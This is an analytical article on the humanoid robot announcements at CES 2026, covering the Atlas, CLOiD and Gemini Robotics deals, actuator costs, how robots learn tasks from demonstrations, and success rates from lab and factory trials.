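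Since August, LG has been testing CLOiD at its washing machine plant in Tennessee. Hwang (2026) reports in *LG전자 美 테네시 공장, 누적 생산 1000만대 돌파* that the robot carries washer top panels and sorts and stacks drain pumps. The plant already has about 300 industrial robots and has automated about 70% of its processes, so CLOiD has to prove useful for work that LG had not found worth automating in other ways. Hwang gives no speeds or error rates for these tests, so it is unclear whether CLOiD has become faster since January.

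LG plans to unveil the next version of CLOiD, which will have legs, in Las Vegas on January 5, 2027, and is developing three sizes, with better hands expected, according to Nam (2026), in *LG to unveil bipedal humanoid robot at CES 2027*. Legs would let the robot climb stairs, but it would lose much of the stability that LG had cited as a reason for using wheels. LG's invitation shows the new CLOiD walking into a living space. The company has not announced a price or release date, and Gangwar (2026), in *LG is bringing a two-legged CLOiD robot to CES 2027*, wrote that it was unclear whether CLOiD will ever go on sale.

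## What did Nvidia, Google, Hyundai and LG announce?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in the company's press release that "the ChatGPT moment for robotics is here" (NVIDIA, 2026). In his keynote on January 5 he said only that it was "nearly here", and a year earlier it had been "around the corner", as Fortune pointed out. Although the claim in the release is in the present tense, the routine legal notice at the end lists the arrival of this moment among its "forward-looking statements", a term in US securities law for expectations that may not come true.

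ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, let anyone with a web browser use a language model for almost any writing task, and many millions of people were doing so within months. A robot equivalent would presumably be a machine that could do many jobs without specialists preparing it for each one. Atlas could not yet do that, as it had needed several days of training for its booth task at CES.

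Fortune also found a weakness in the comparison with ChatGPT, since the models behind it had existed for several years and its success came from a product that people found easy to use. Even a very capable robot model would spread much more slowly than ChatGPT did, because a robot maker has to build and deliver every unit, while people can use a chatbot by opening a web page. Mistakes are also a bigger obstacle for robots, since a wrong movement can damage a car or injure someone, while a chatbot's wrong answer often does little harm.

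Huang also said physical AI could revolutionize manufacturing and logistics, which he valued at $50 trillion, according to TelecomTV's *Humanoid robots take centre stage at CES 2026* (2026). That is the size of the industries where robots might work, not the amount anyone will spend on robots. The world economy produces well over $100 trillion a year, so the figure probably adds up companies' sales, which count a sheet of steel once when the mill sells it and again as part of a car. If robots did work worth 1% of that amount, it would still come to $500 billion a year.

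### What does Nvidia sell to robot makers?

Nvidia doesn't build robots of its own. Rev Lebaredian, its vice president of simulation technology, told Fortune in 2025 that the strategy was to supply the picks and shovels, like the merchants who sold tools to gold miners. At CES it announced several of these:

- Jetson modules are the computers that go inside a robot. The new T4000 costs $1,999 in orders of 1,000 and runs on about 70 watts, roughly what an old-fashioned light bulb uses, which matters in a machine with a battery.
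- Cosmos is a family of models that can generate artificial scenes, so developers can train and test robots on situations they have never filmed.
- GR00T N1.6 is a vision-language-action model for humanoids.
- Isaac Lab-Arena tests a robot's skills in simulation, and OSMO organizes the computing work across a developer's own machines and rented ones.

Everything on this list except the computers is free to download. A start-up can therefore skip the most expensive stage of training, but it still needs powerful chips, which Nvidia also sells, to adapt the models and run the simulations.

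If Hyundai put a $1,999 Nvidia module in each of the 30,000 robots it plans to build each year, Nvidia would receive about $60 million annually. Atlas may need a more expensive module, but Nvidia would probably still earn more from data centers, where its chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and a single customer may want thousands.

Nvidia therefore has a strong interest in Huang's forecast. It earns money when companies develop robots, whether or not those robots pay for themselves. It also doesn't depend on any one robot maker, since Boston Dynamics, AgiBot, LG and the British company Humanoid all use its technology. The forecast may still be right, and Nvidia probably knows more about its customers' plans than most outsiders do. But it would lose much less than a robot maker if the forecast turned out to be five years too early.

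Fortune's main objection was that better AI might not be enough. Robot makers still have to combine hardware, software, sensors and safety systems into a machine that works reliably at a sensible cost, which is slow and expensive. CCS Insight, a technology research firm, thought the AI itself was still inadequate. According to TelecomTV, the firm wrote before the show that general-purpose humanoids needed "significant progress" in models that can learn from the world and interact with it. Little that Atlas or CLOiD did at the show would have changed that view.

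CCS Insight's objection has weakened somewhat since January because robot models have improved quickly. Fortune's objection is harder to answer with a new model because it concerns years of engineering and factory work.

### How firm were the deals?

The other announcements differed greatly in how much they committed anyone to do.

| Announcement | Who would supply what | How firm it was at CES |
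|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind and Boston Dynamics | DeepMind supplies AI models; Boston Dynamics supplies Atlas robots | Joint research, with no public price or deadline |
| Hyundai Mobis and Boston Dynamics | Mobis supplies actuators for Atlas | Supply starts when Atlas enters mass production |
| LG's AXIUM actuators | LG makes actuators for service robots | A new brand with no named customer |
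| Nvidia and LG | Nvidia supplies technology for CLOiD | Already in use |
| Mobileye and Mentee Robotics | Mobileye buys the whole start-up for $900 million | Binding contract, subject to closing conditions |
| Qualcomm and Figure AI | Qualcomm supplies processors for humanoids | Joint work on a design, with no announced order |

### What did Google DeepMind agree to do?

Boston Dynamics and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced a partnership that aims to put DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models into the new Atlas (Boston Dynamics, 2026). Researchers at both companies would start work "in the coming months", and the robot's first tasks would be in the car industry. TelecomTV described Google's partner as Hyundai rather than Boston Dynamics.

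DeepMind needs capable robots to try its large AI models on, and Boston Dynamics has the robots but lacks such models. Their joint research would use a new fleet of Atlases, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Gemini Robotics models will power Boston Dynamics' Atlas*. TechSpot reported that the deal also covered Spot, and that Gemini-powered Atlases would soon attempt a range of tasks in Hyundai's car factories.

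Boston Dynamics has more than three decades of experience, but Alberto Rodriguez, who directs robot behavior for Atlas, said the company wanted the deal because it knew it needed a partner to help develop new vision-language-action models for such a complex robot. The deal also made Google a partner of a company it had once owned.

The announcement doesn't give a price or a deadline, and it doesn't commit either side to working only with the other. DeepMind also offers the same models to Atlas's competitors.

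During the show, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, also highlighted the hiring of Aaron Saunders, formerly chief technology officer of Boston Dynamics, as vice president of hardware engineering. DeepMind had hired Saunders in November 2025, before the partnership was announced at the show, The Decoder reported. The hire suggests that DeepMind wants its own expertise in robot bodies. That could make the partnership easier, since Saunders knows Atlas well, or eventually make DeepMind less dependent on Boston Dynamics.

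### Has the DeepMind work produced anything yet?

The published results have come mostly from other robots. Drew reports in *Google's New Model Makes Robotic Brains Slightly Smarter* that DeepMind released Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a model that helps robots understand their surroundings, earlier in 2026, and that Boston Dynamics helped demonstrate it.

A larger release, Gemini Robotics 2, followed on July 30. It was the first DeepMind model that could control a humanoid's whole body, including its legs. But the demonstration used Apollo 2, a humanoid made by the Texas company Apptronik. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) describes how Apollo was asked to put a watering can in a green bin on a bottom shelf. It walked to a table, picked up the can, took a few steps to the shelves and put it in place. Parada, who leads robotics at DeepMind, acknowledged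 that the robots still needed to move faster. Boston Dynamics appears only in the closing acknowledgments, alongside Apptronik and the German company Agile Robots.

A companion announcement that day featured Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, Spot, rather than Atlas. Spot fetched a popcorn snack in response to a spoken or written request. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) explains that the model directed Spot by calling on its existing software for navigating and moving its arm, so Gemini chose the steps and Boston Dynamics' software carried them out. This is useful, but far from teaching Atlas to handle car parts. Google also published the code and opened the model to outside developers, so a Spot owner could try something similar without a partnership.

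Some of the test results in the same announcement matter more for factory work. A robot needs to detect whether it has finished a job, or it may leave a part half inserted and go on to the next one. Hansen and Xu's model used videos of tasks to estimate which fifth of the task the robot had reached. It was right 57.4% of the time, compared with about 20% for random guessing, but a factory would want a much more dependable check. The model did better at finding the exact moment of an event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy.

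Seven months after the announcement, a rival humanoid publicly demonstrated the kind of control that Boston Dynamics had wanted DeepMind's help with. The lack of an Atlas demonstration in July doesn't show that the partnership was failing. DeepMind had worked with Apptronik for longer, and the new Atlas was only starting production in January. The companies may also prefer to keep early factory results private.

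DeepMind limited July's vision-language-action models to early-access partners. Boston Dynamics' advantage is probably early access to such models and the chance to help adapt them to its robot, though Apptronik evidently has the same advantage. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids*, judged that dexterity still lagged behind. On November 10, Parada (2026) announced a successor to the July models in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. DeepMind called it its most capable vision-language-action model, with better dexterity, reliability and safety.

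### Why do actuators matter so much to the cost?

DeepMind is working on the robot's software, and Hyundai Mobis is to supply its actuators, which make up about 60% of the material cost of a humanoid, according to The Investor (2026). Halving the price of actuators would therefore cut the material cost by about 30%, compared with about 20% for halving the price of everything else, including the computer, cameras, batteries and frame.

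An actuator is expensive partly because of its gears, which LG Electronics calls the reducer. An electric motor works best when it spins quickly, but a robot's elbow has to move slowly and with great force. A reducer with a ratio of 100 to 1 slows 3,000 revolutions a minute to 30 and multiplies the turning force by nearly 100, because some is lost to friction.

Those gears have to fit together very closely. If the shoulder gears have a tenth of a degree of slack, a hand 80 cm away can be off by about 1.4 mm, which might be enough to miss a slot. The elbow and wrist add their own errors. The gears also have to survive millions of movements and the occasional fall, so a manufacturer can't simply use cheaper ones.

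Atlas has about 23 of these units across its two main types, so saving $100 on each would cut the cost of a robot by $2,300, or $69 million a year at Hyundai's planned output of 30,000 robots a year. By contrast, once a company has paid to develop software, putting it on another robot costs almost nothing.

**Hyundai Mobis** called its agreement with Boston Dynamics a "strategic collaboration" in a press release (Hyundai Mobis, 2026). It will supply the actuators for Atlas in line with the robot's mass-production schedule, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Mobis Partners with Boston Dynamics and Qualcomm* (2026). A delay in mass production would therefore delay Mobis's actuator sales. The two companies also plan to develop the actuators together and build a supply chain for them.

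Boston Dynamics, Mobis's first robotics customer, is a sister company that Mobis partly owns, so the deal is poor evidence that Mobis could win an order against outside competitors. A parts maker is usually reluctant to build a production line before it has orders, and a robot maker can't get a low price until someone has built one. Hyundai can solve this problem because it controls both companies and can tell them to go ahead together. But Boston Dynamics may have to keep buying from Mobis even if another supplier becomes cheaper or better.

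**LG** introduced AXIUM, a brand of actuators for service robots, but its announcement named no buyer, price or start date. LG argued that its experience with home appliance components would help it make the actuators light, compact and efficient. This is plausible, since LG already makes motors in large numbers for machines such as washers.

LG said advanced robots require dozens of types of actuator, and presented its ability to make many varieties as a strength. Boston Dynamics, however, has built Atlas around only two or three types. If other robot makers copy that approach instead of continuing to use a different motor in each joint, LG's flexibility will be worth less, and a supplier that makes a few designs very cheaply will have the advantage.

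LG was already an Nvidia customer. At CES, Nvidia listed LG's CLOiD among the new robots using its Jetson Thor computer, though LG's release mentioned only "a chipset". In June 2026 the two companies formed a broader partnership, which includes plans for an "autonomous manufacturing ecosystem" that would use AI to connect purchasing, production, logistics and delivery, according to CBT News. Particle News' *Nvidia Teams With Hyundai and LG to Build AI Factories for Robots*, a summary of other outlets' reports, adds that they will jointly develop motor systems and mechanical hardware for humanoids. If so, LG has found a well-known partner for the kind of actuators it was promoting in January, but it still needs robot makers to buy them because Nvidia doesn't build robots.

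### What did Mobileye buy?

Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance technology for cars, signed the week's most binding agreement on January 6, a contract to buy the four-year-old Israeli humanoid maker Mentee Robotics for $900 million. The price consisted of about $612 million in cash and the rest in up to 26.2 million Mobileye shares, according to Mobileye (2026). Mobileye says in a later description of its business that the purchase has gone through.

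Mobileye argued that self-driving cars and humanoids need similar AI because both must interpret a scene, predict what people will do next and act safely despite uncertainty. Mobileye also has long experience of proving to carmakers that its products are safe, which few robot start-ups can match. Mentee brought its own actuators, hands and motor controls, and a method for training robots entirely in simulation.

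The similarity between cars and factory robots is limited, because a robot has to handle objects all day, while a car mostly has to avoid them. Experience with traffic should help a humanoid avoid people, but it probably won't help much with gripping a slippery part.

The price is also hard to interpret because Amnon Shashua was on both sides of the deal. He founded both companies, and was chief executive of Mobileye and chairman and a major shareholder of Mentee. Mentee was valued at $162 million in its latest funding round, according to Globes' *Mobileye buys Shashua’s Mentee Robotics for $900m*, so Mobileye paid more than five times as much. CTech's *Mobileye acquires Shashua’s robotics startup for $900 million* noted that Mentee had no reported revenue.

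Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, took no part in the board's decision. A committee of independent directors recommended the purchase, and Intel, Mobileye's majority owner, approved it. These safeguards are proper for a deal of this kind and make it less likely that Mobileye overpaid to benefit him. But no outside buyer had to outbid a rival, so I would not treat $900 million as a market price for a humanoid start-up.

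Mobileye expected Mentee's first trials at customers' sites, without teleoperation, during 2026 and aimed for series production in 2028.

### Can Qualcomm compete with Nvidia?

Qualcomm, best known for smartphone processors, announced a robot processor called the Dragonwing IQ10. Its experience with phones is relevant because humanoids also need a lot of computing from a small battery. Qualcomm (2026) listed many partners, though some of those relationships were at an early stage. Figure AI was working with Qualcomm to "define" its next computer design. The announcement listed Kuka, a German maker of industrial robots, among the companies Qualcomm was working with, but further down said only that the two were in discussions. The Motion 2 humanoid at Qualcomm's booth, made by the Vietnamese company VinMotion, used the earlier IQ9.

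Qualcomm (2026) announced in March a long-term collaboration with NEURA Robotics, a German maker of humanoids and other robots, to design the "brain" and "nervous system" of future robots around Qualcomm's processors. Nvidia had also named NEURA in January as a user of its robot computer and models. A robot maker can evidently use both suppliers, perhaps with one chip for demanding AI and another for quick, low-power control, so being listed as one company's partner doesn't mean it has chosen that company over the other. In August Qualcomm also launched a robotics initiative in Japan, with a new center there.

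Hyundai Mobis also made an agreement with Qualcomm at CES, mainly for cars whose features depend on software. This agreement is separate from the Atlas actuator deal, although Mobis announced them together.

### What did Nvidia and Hyundai agree in June?

Huang visited Hyundai's headquarters in Seoul on June 8, 2026, where robots were watering plants, making deliveries and guarding the lobby. After he held talks with Chung Euisun, Hyundai's executive chair, the companies presented an expanded plan to turn robotics and other physical AI from research into industrial products. Huang told reporters they were "very very close" to industrializing robotics (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia and Hyundai deepen their robotics push around Atlas*). The plans also involved a $5.9 billion "AI Valley" in South Korea.

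Much of this built on an existing relationship. Hyundai Motor Group had already agreed to use Nvidia's computing and software to develop cars and robots, and Boston Dynamics had put Nvidia's Jetson Thor computer in Atlas. The main addition seems to be scale. Hyundai will use thousands of Nvidia's chips in a supercomputer that trains AI for self-driving cars, factories and robots, Particle News reported. Nvidia would be paid for the computing well before Atlas brought in any money from factory work.

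The agreement was much vaguer about the robots. It included no new model and no commitment to buy a specific number, according to Goargula AI News (2026), which called it a statement of direction. ActuIA pointed out that Nvidia's announcement also left out Hyundai's target of 30,000 Atlases a year. Nvidia may only have been unwilling to vouch for another company's forecast. Still, Huang gave no number or date against which to check his "very very close."

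Hyundai's most valuable contribution may be its own factories, because Nvidia and DeepMind can't easily get that kind of access elsewhere. At an AI summit in San Francisco, Chung argued that decades of running plants around the world would let the group test new technology quickly in real conditions and then expand its use, according to Hyundai Motor Group.

More than 25,000 of the robots, or 83% of the planned capacity, would go to Hyundai and Kia's production lines, according to ActuIA. The percentage may be misleading, since the planned capacity is 30,000 robots a year and the 25,000 could be a total over several years. Either way, Hyundai expects to be its own main customer. This gives Boston Dynamics a dependable source of orders, but weaker evidence of demand than sales to an unrelated company would provide. Hyundai also needs its workers' cooperation, and one of its unions has objected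 to bringing in the robots without an agreement first.

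## How does a humanoid learn a factory task?

Access to Hyundai's factories is valuable because humanoids now learn most of their handling skills from examples, and a working plant is a good place to collect those examples. In the older method, engineers wrote a program for each job, specifying where the arm should go, how it should grip and what to do if a part was missing. That takes too long for a robot meant to switch jobs, and it hardly works for rope or cloth.

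In August 2025, Boston Dynamics and Toyota Research Institute (TRI), a laboratory owned by the carmaker Toyota, showed an alternative on the Atlas prototype. They call it a large behavior model, meaning a neural network trained on demonstrations of many different tasks. It is a type of robot foundation model, which developers train broadly once and then adapt to new jobs. On Atlas, this single network directed both the hands and the feet. Earlier humanoids with similar abilities typically used separate systems for walking and for the arms, according to Toyota Research Institute (2025).

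Boston Dynamics describes a four-stage cycle. People record demonstrations, staff check and label the recordings, and engineers train one network on all the tasks together and then test it. The tests show what kind of recording is missing, and the cycle starts again.

### How do people record the demonstrations?

The operator wears a virtual-reality headset that shows the view from Atlas's head cameras in 3D. When the operator's hand moves a centimeter, so does the robot's. The first version tracked the operator's head, hands and chest, so Atlas could crouch and stretch but couldn't take a step. Boston Dynamics then added a tracker for each foot. The foot trackers helped even with emptying a bin on the floor, because the robot has to stand with its feet wide apart and its knees bent to avoid hitting the bin.

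The operator doesn't have to keep Atlas upright, because a model predictive controller does that. This software repeatedly calculates how the body will move over the next moment and selects motor commands that keep it balanced and stop the arms from hitting the legs. The trained network later sends its commands through the same controller, so TRI's statement that the network has "direct control of the entire robot" needs some qualification. The network sets target positions for the hands and feet, and the controller, which is an older technology, moves them there without letting the robot fall.

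Boston Dynamics also records demonstrations in simulation and on a test stand with only Atlas's upper body. The stand has the same arms, hands and software as the full robot, so its recordings can help train both.

### What does the network learn?

The network receives recent camera images, the robot's joint positions and a written instruction, and produces a plan of 48 steps. At 30 steps a second, each plan covers 1.6 seconds.

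Each step specifies the finger joints, the turn of the neck, and the position and angle of the torso, both hands and both feet. That is at least 45 numbers per step, or more than 2,000 for a plan. Atlas generally carries out only the first 24 steps, which take 0.8 seconds, before the network makes a new plan from newer images. Planning further ahead than that helps keep a long reach smooth, and replanning early stops small errors from building up.

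The network has 450 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The largest language models have more than a thousand times as many. A small network contains much less information about the world, but it can produce output quickly, and a robot in the middle of a movement can't wait long.

### How do diffusion and flow matching work?

The obvious way to learn from demonstrations, predicting the average of what the operators did, fails when there are two good ways to do something. If half the operators reached around a post on the left and half on the right, the average movement hits the post.

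Diffusion avoids this by starting with random numbers and gradually turning them into one plausible plan. During training, a computer adds random noise to a recorded movement, and the network learns to estimate the noise. When the robot is working, it starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time. TRI LBM Team (2025), in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, write each round as:

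Aₖ₋₁ = α (Aₖ − γ · ε(O, Aₖ, k))

Here Aₖ is the plan with k rounds of cleaning left, O is what the robot observes, and ε is the network's estimate of the noise. The number γ sets how much of that estimate to subtract, and α rescales the result. After the last round, A₀ is a plan the robot can follow.

For Atlas, the engineers used a closely related method called flow matching, in which the network learns a direction of travel instead of an amount of noise. Suppose that one number in a recorded plan, the distance the hand should reach forward, is 30 cm, and that the random starting value is -10 cm. In training, the computer picks a point between the two, say 10 cm, gives it to the network with the camera images, and trains the network to output +40, the change in cm from the starting value to the recorded one.

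When the robot is working, it has no recording to compare with, so it starts from a random value and uses the network's outputs to adjust it in short steps. With ten steps, each would add about 4 cm. The network does this for all 2,000 or so numbers at once, so the movements of the feet and torso match those of the hands. A different random start may send the hand to the other side of the post, but will rarely send it into the post.

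### What happens when a part slips?

Suppose Atlas is moving a metal part from a cart to a shelf and the part slips out of its hand:

1. **At 0 seconds,** the network plans the next 1.6 seconds of movement toward the shelf, and Atlas begins the first 24 steps.
2. **At 0.3 seconds,** the part falls. The plan is already fixed, so the empty hand keeps moving toward the shelf.
3. **At 0.8 seconds,** the network receives images with the part on the floor. The finger joints have also closed further than they could have around the part.
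4. **The next plan** begins with a step back and a crouch, because the training data includes similar scenes in which an operator did that.
5. **A few plans later,** the hand closes on the part. The scene now looks like the ordinary task again, so the network's plans lead back to the shelf.

The first versions of the network could not recover from dropped parts. Boston Dynamics recorded people recovering from such mishaps and retrained the network, without changing its design or writing a rule for dropped parts.

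This makes new behavior much quicker to add, but somebody has to anticipate the mishap first. A robot that has only seen parts land in the open might fail to retrieve one that rolls under the cart. Atlas could also take up to 0.8 seconds, plus computing time, to respond, which is longer than an object takes to fall from waist height.

### What could Atlas do with this method?

The main test was sorting parts of Spot robots. In an uncut video, Atlas folds Spot's legs and puts them on a shelf, pulls out a low bin and fills it with face plates, then turns around and moves handfuls of other parts from a second bin into a cart. Researchers interfered by closing a box's lid and sliding the box across the floor, and Atlas adjusted. One network did all three steps, but each step began with a new written instruction, so something outside the network had to choose the next step.

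On the upper-body test stand, one other network could tie a rope, turn over a barstool, spread a tablecloth and handle a 22-pound (10 kg) car tire. The engineers used the same process to train it for each task. Programming a robot by hand to spread a tablecloth would be extremely difficult.

Atlas can also perform tasks faster than its operators demonstrated them. Each plan sets the timing of every movement, so engineers can speed up the plan without retraining. They could usually run tasks 1.5 to 2 times as fast without much loss of performance. This is useful because steering a robot through a headset is slower than using one's own hands, but it has limits. Speeding up the robot doesn't make a dropped part fall faster, and it makes a hanging cable swing more.

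The uncut video shows that Atlas could do the whole job. Boston Dynamics published no success rates with it, and a factory operator would need to know how often the robot fails.

### Does training on many tasks help with a new one?

TRI's controlled study gives better evidence, although it used robot arms rather than Atlas. The TRI LBM Team trained its models on about 1,700 hours of recordings, drawn from public data and more than 500 of the laboratory's own tasks. The team then fine-tuned the models, or adapted them to particular tasks, and compared them with specialist networks, each trained on a single task.

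The researchers took unusual care to compare the networks fairly. The people running the robots tested the networks in random order, without knowing which one they were testing. Before each attempt, they matched the objects on the table to a picture so that every network started with the same layout. The study included 1,800 real-world trials, generally 50 for each network on each task and set of conditions, and many more in simulation.

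Broad training helped most when conditions changed. On 16 simple simulated tasks, the fine-tuned model was clearly better than the specialist on three under familiar conditions and on ten after the researchers altered the scene. Factory scenes change often, for example when a supplier changes a box or someone moves a rack.

It also reduced the number of demonstrations needed. In a test of setting a breakfast table, a model fine-tuned on 15% of the demonstrations outperformed a specialist model trained on all of them, which never completed the task. Across five complex simulated tasks, fine-tuned models matched specialist models with less than 30% of the data.

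The broad model was much less impressive without fine-tuning. In eight real-world comparisons on tasks it had already seen, it never clearly beat the specialist and did worse in three. The team later found an error in how they processed its training data, which may partly explain these results. Even after fine-tuning, success rates were low on complex tasks such as fitting a brake rotor to a bicycle. The researchers chose difficult conditions to make differences easier to see, so these rates don't predict performance on easier factory jobs.

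In a simulated test, the fine-tuned robot was supposed to turn a cup upside down, but in 89 of 200 attempts it never left its starting position. This failure would worry a plant manager more than a low average because it is hard to diagnose. If a conventional program stopped there, an engineer could inspect the instruction responsible, but in a neural network the cause is spread over millions of numbers.

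The study gives Hyundai reason to hope that each new job will need fewer demonstrations than the last. It doesn't show that Atlas could start a new job without local training, and the several days of preparation for CES suggest that it couldn't.

### How can a slower model direct a faster one?

A large behavior model plans less than two seconds ahead, so a robot working all day in a factory also needs a way to decide which part comes next and detect when a rack is full.

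Google DeepMind divides this work between two models. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) describes a reasoning model, Gemini Robotics-ER, that breaks a request into steps and sends them one at a time to a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which moves the robot. The reasoning model uses camera images to determine when each step is finished. If the request is to pack a suitcase for London, for example, the reasoning model could check the weather forecast and instruct the VLA model to pack a rain jacket. The VLA model would divide that step into actions lasting a few seconds, such as taking the jacket from the wardrobe. In a car plant, the reasoning model could check the production order instead of the forecast.

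Speed is the main reason for using two models. A larger model can reason better, but its answer may arrive after the scene has changed. The Gemini team found this problem when they tested whether models could tell from live video that a robot had finished a step.

They then tried the combination on eight long tasks with two kinds of two-armed robot. The movement model alone achieved progress scores of up to 44%, which include partial credit. With the reasoning model in charge, scores were often near 80%. The team also tested an ordinary Gemini model as the planner, to see whether the special training for robots mattered:

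| Cause of failure | Ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash as planner | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 as planner |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| Ended a step too early or late | 6% | 4% |
| Robot could not do the step | 13% | 9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

Most of the improvement came from better plans. The better system still failed 22% of the time, and fewer than half of those failures came from the movements.

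The movement model can also write short notes about what to do next before it acts. When Apptronik's Apollo was packing a bag, a water bottle slipped from its right hand and landed near its left. The model's next note was to pick up the bottle with the left hand. Atlas's network might have produced a similar movement, but without a note for engineers to read afterward. The notes make mistakes easier to trace, provided they match what the robot actually does.

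This division has since become common. NVIDIA says its GR00T N1.6 draws on a separate reasoning model called Cosmos Reason. DeepMind's July 2026 version can run tasks involving hundreds of decisions over several minutes and coordinate several robots, according to The Robot Report's *Google DeepMind says Gemini Robotics 2 enables full body control* (2026). In August 2025, Boston Dynamics listed this kind of model among its next research steps for Atlas, and the DeepMind partnership announced at CES is meant to supply it.

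### Where can enough training data come from?

Developers of language models could start with the text on the internet. Nobody had a similar store of robot movements, because until recently few robots did anything varied enough to be worth recording. TRI's 1,700 hours are less than one person typically works in a year. The largest pooled collection that the TRI team mention, Open X-Embodiment, has more than a million recorded movements, but they come from 22 types of robot.

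| Source of data | Example | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| People steering the robot | Atlas | Records the right movements for that robot | Takes a person's time for every hour recorded |
| Other kinds of robot | Gemini Robotics | Makes use of existing recordings | Helps less if the bodies are very different |
| Simulation | GR00T and Cosmos | Fast and cheap | Imitates friction and soft materials poorly |
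| Robots practicing by themselves | Tesla's plan for Optimus | Uses real objects without an operator | Needs many robots and a way to judge success |

**Teleoperation** is the most direct source of training data, and Hyundai has set up the Robotics Metaplant Application Center (RMAC) in Georgia partly to train Atlas. Every hour of data adds to the cost, so companies are looking for other sources. TRI's follow-up, *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies* (2026), examined what other data to mix in when training large behavior models.

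**Other robots' data** especially helps humanoids because they have the least of their own. In the *Gemini Robotics 1.5* tests, the humanoid Apollo could perform skills that people had recorded only on ALOHA, a pair of small tabletop arms. DeepMind's Motion Transfer training method, which looks for what different robots' movements have in common, helped Apollo less than it helped the two-armed robots, probably because Apollo's body is so different from theirs. DeepMind's newest small model can adapt to an unfamiliar two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples, but adapting to a whole humanoid is much harder.

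**Simulation** can produce data far more quickly. Nvidia's Cosmos models can generate artificial scenes and predict how a scene will change, and GR00T learns from such data. In March 2025 Nvidia said it had generated 780,000 artificial movements in 11 hours, equivalent to 6,500 hours of demonstrations, or almost four times as much data as TRI used. Adding these movements to real recordings improved the first GR00T model's performance by 40% over real recordings alone.

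In its paper on that first model, GR00T N1, Nvidia also reported tests on a real humanoid made by Fourier. With only a tenth of the available demonstrations, the model succeeded 42.6% of the time, against 10.2% for a diffusion network trained from scratch. With all the demonstrations, the rates were 76.8% and 46.4%. Nvidia was testing its own product, but TRI also found independently that broad training reduces the number of new demonstrations a task needs.

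Simulation is also useful for testing. DeepMind ran more than 90% of its test attempts for Gemini Robotics 1.5 in a simulator, after checking that it ranked models in much the same order as tests on real robots did. DeepMind still used real robots for the final comparisons. A simulator can show which of two models is better without accurately predicting how often either would drop a part.

Tesla's approach is **practice by real robots**. Musk has described a plan for 10,000 to 20,000 Optimus robots to try tasks by themselves. A fleet of 10,000 would collect 1,700 hours of experience in about ten minutes. Much of this would be failed attempts, which are useful only if the system can tell them from successes. Google's July reasoning model should make this easier, since Hansen and Xu describe it as a step change in understanding video. Someone would also have to put the objects back after each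 attempt and repair the robots, unless the robots learned to do that too. The plan could still work very well for tasks that a machine can check, such as whether a part is in the correct slot.

### Do the models cope with unfamiliar objects and places?

The Gemini team tested its models on four kinds of unfamiliar situation. Three were changes in appearance (such as different lighting), changes in wording, and changes that require a new movement. The fourth and hardest was a new task in a new place. Gemini Robotics 1.5 did better than its predecessors on all four, on two-armed robots and on the Apollo humanoid. The comparison somewhat overstates the new design's advantage, since at least one of the older models had less training data.

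DeepMind published success rates for individual tasks with its July 2026 model, Gemini Robotics 2. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* and eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2* reported these figures:

| Task | Robot | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up from a shelf | Apollo, whole body | 76.3% |
| Pick up from a table | Apollo, whole body | 68.4% |
| Pick up from the floor | Apollo, whole body | 45.7% |
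| Insert a part precisely | Two-armed robot, two-finger grippers | 89.6% |
| Unscrew a light bulb | Apollo, five-finger hand | 92% |
| Screw in a light bulb | Apollo, five-finger hand | 36% |
| Tie a trash bag | Apollo, five-finger hand | 44% |
| Seal a ziplock bag | Apollo, five-finger hand | 40% |
| Use a dustpan | Apollo, five-finger hand | 32% |

The simple grippers generally did better than the humanlike hands, as eesel AI pointed out. The tasks were different, so the comparison isn't fair, but it suggests that a factory should have a good reason before paying for five-fingered hands. According to Constantin, Kanishka Rao, a director of robotics at DeepMind, told reporters that true dexterity was a distant goal and that robots learn much less efficiently than people, who adjust after one or two mistakes.

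The November model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, was a considerable improvement. DeepMind tested it on more than 200 real tasks, including serving food with tongs, tying bows and transferring liquids with a pipette. Success rates rose by 30% to 100%, depending on the type of task, and the robots worked 20% to 30% faster. If those increases in success are relative to the old rates, a task that succeeded 40% of the time would now succeed 52% to 80% of the time. These figures don't seem to support the "human-level dexterity" advertised on DeepMind's product page. Even if the success rate for screwing in a light bulb had doubled, the robot would still fail more than a quarter of the time.

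The most relevant result for Atlas came from Mercedes-Benz plants in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reported that Apollo 2 moved metal brackets from bins of loose parts into containers with a 96% success rate. The reasoning model kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The robot had to follow the order of the production line, which makes the task very close to the parts sequencing that Hyundai wants Atlas to do.

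This is stronger evidence than a laboratory test because the robot worked autonomously on active production lines. But DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long the trial lasted or how fast the robot worked, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 noted in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). If the 96% refers to single brackets and the robot moved 100 an hour, it would make four mistakes an hour. That could be acceptable if the robot noticed and corrected them, but a wrong bracket that reached the line might delay everyone after it. The trial also does not show how the robot would handle a bracket it had never seen.

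### Does a robot need a sense of touch?

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, argued in his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that humanoids would not become dexterous by the methods most companies were using. He wrote that videos and teleoperation record how hands move but miss most of what they feel. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. He described an experiment in which a person took a match from a box and lit it, then tried again with numbed fingertips. The second attempt took about four times as long, although the person could see just as well and already knew what to do.

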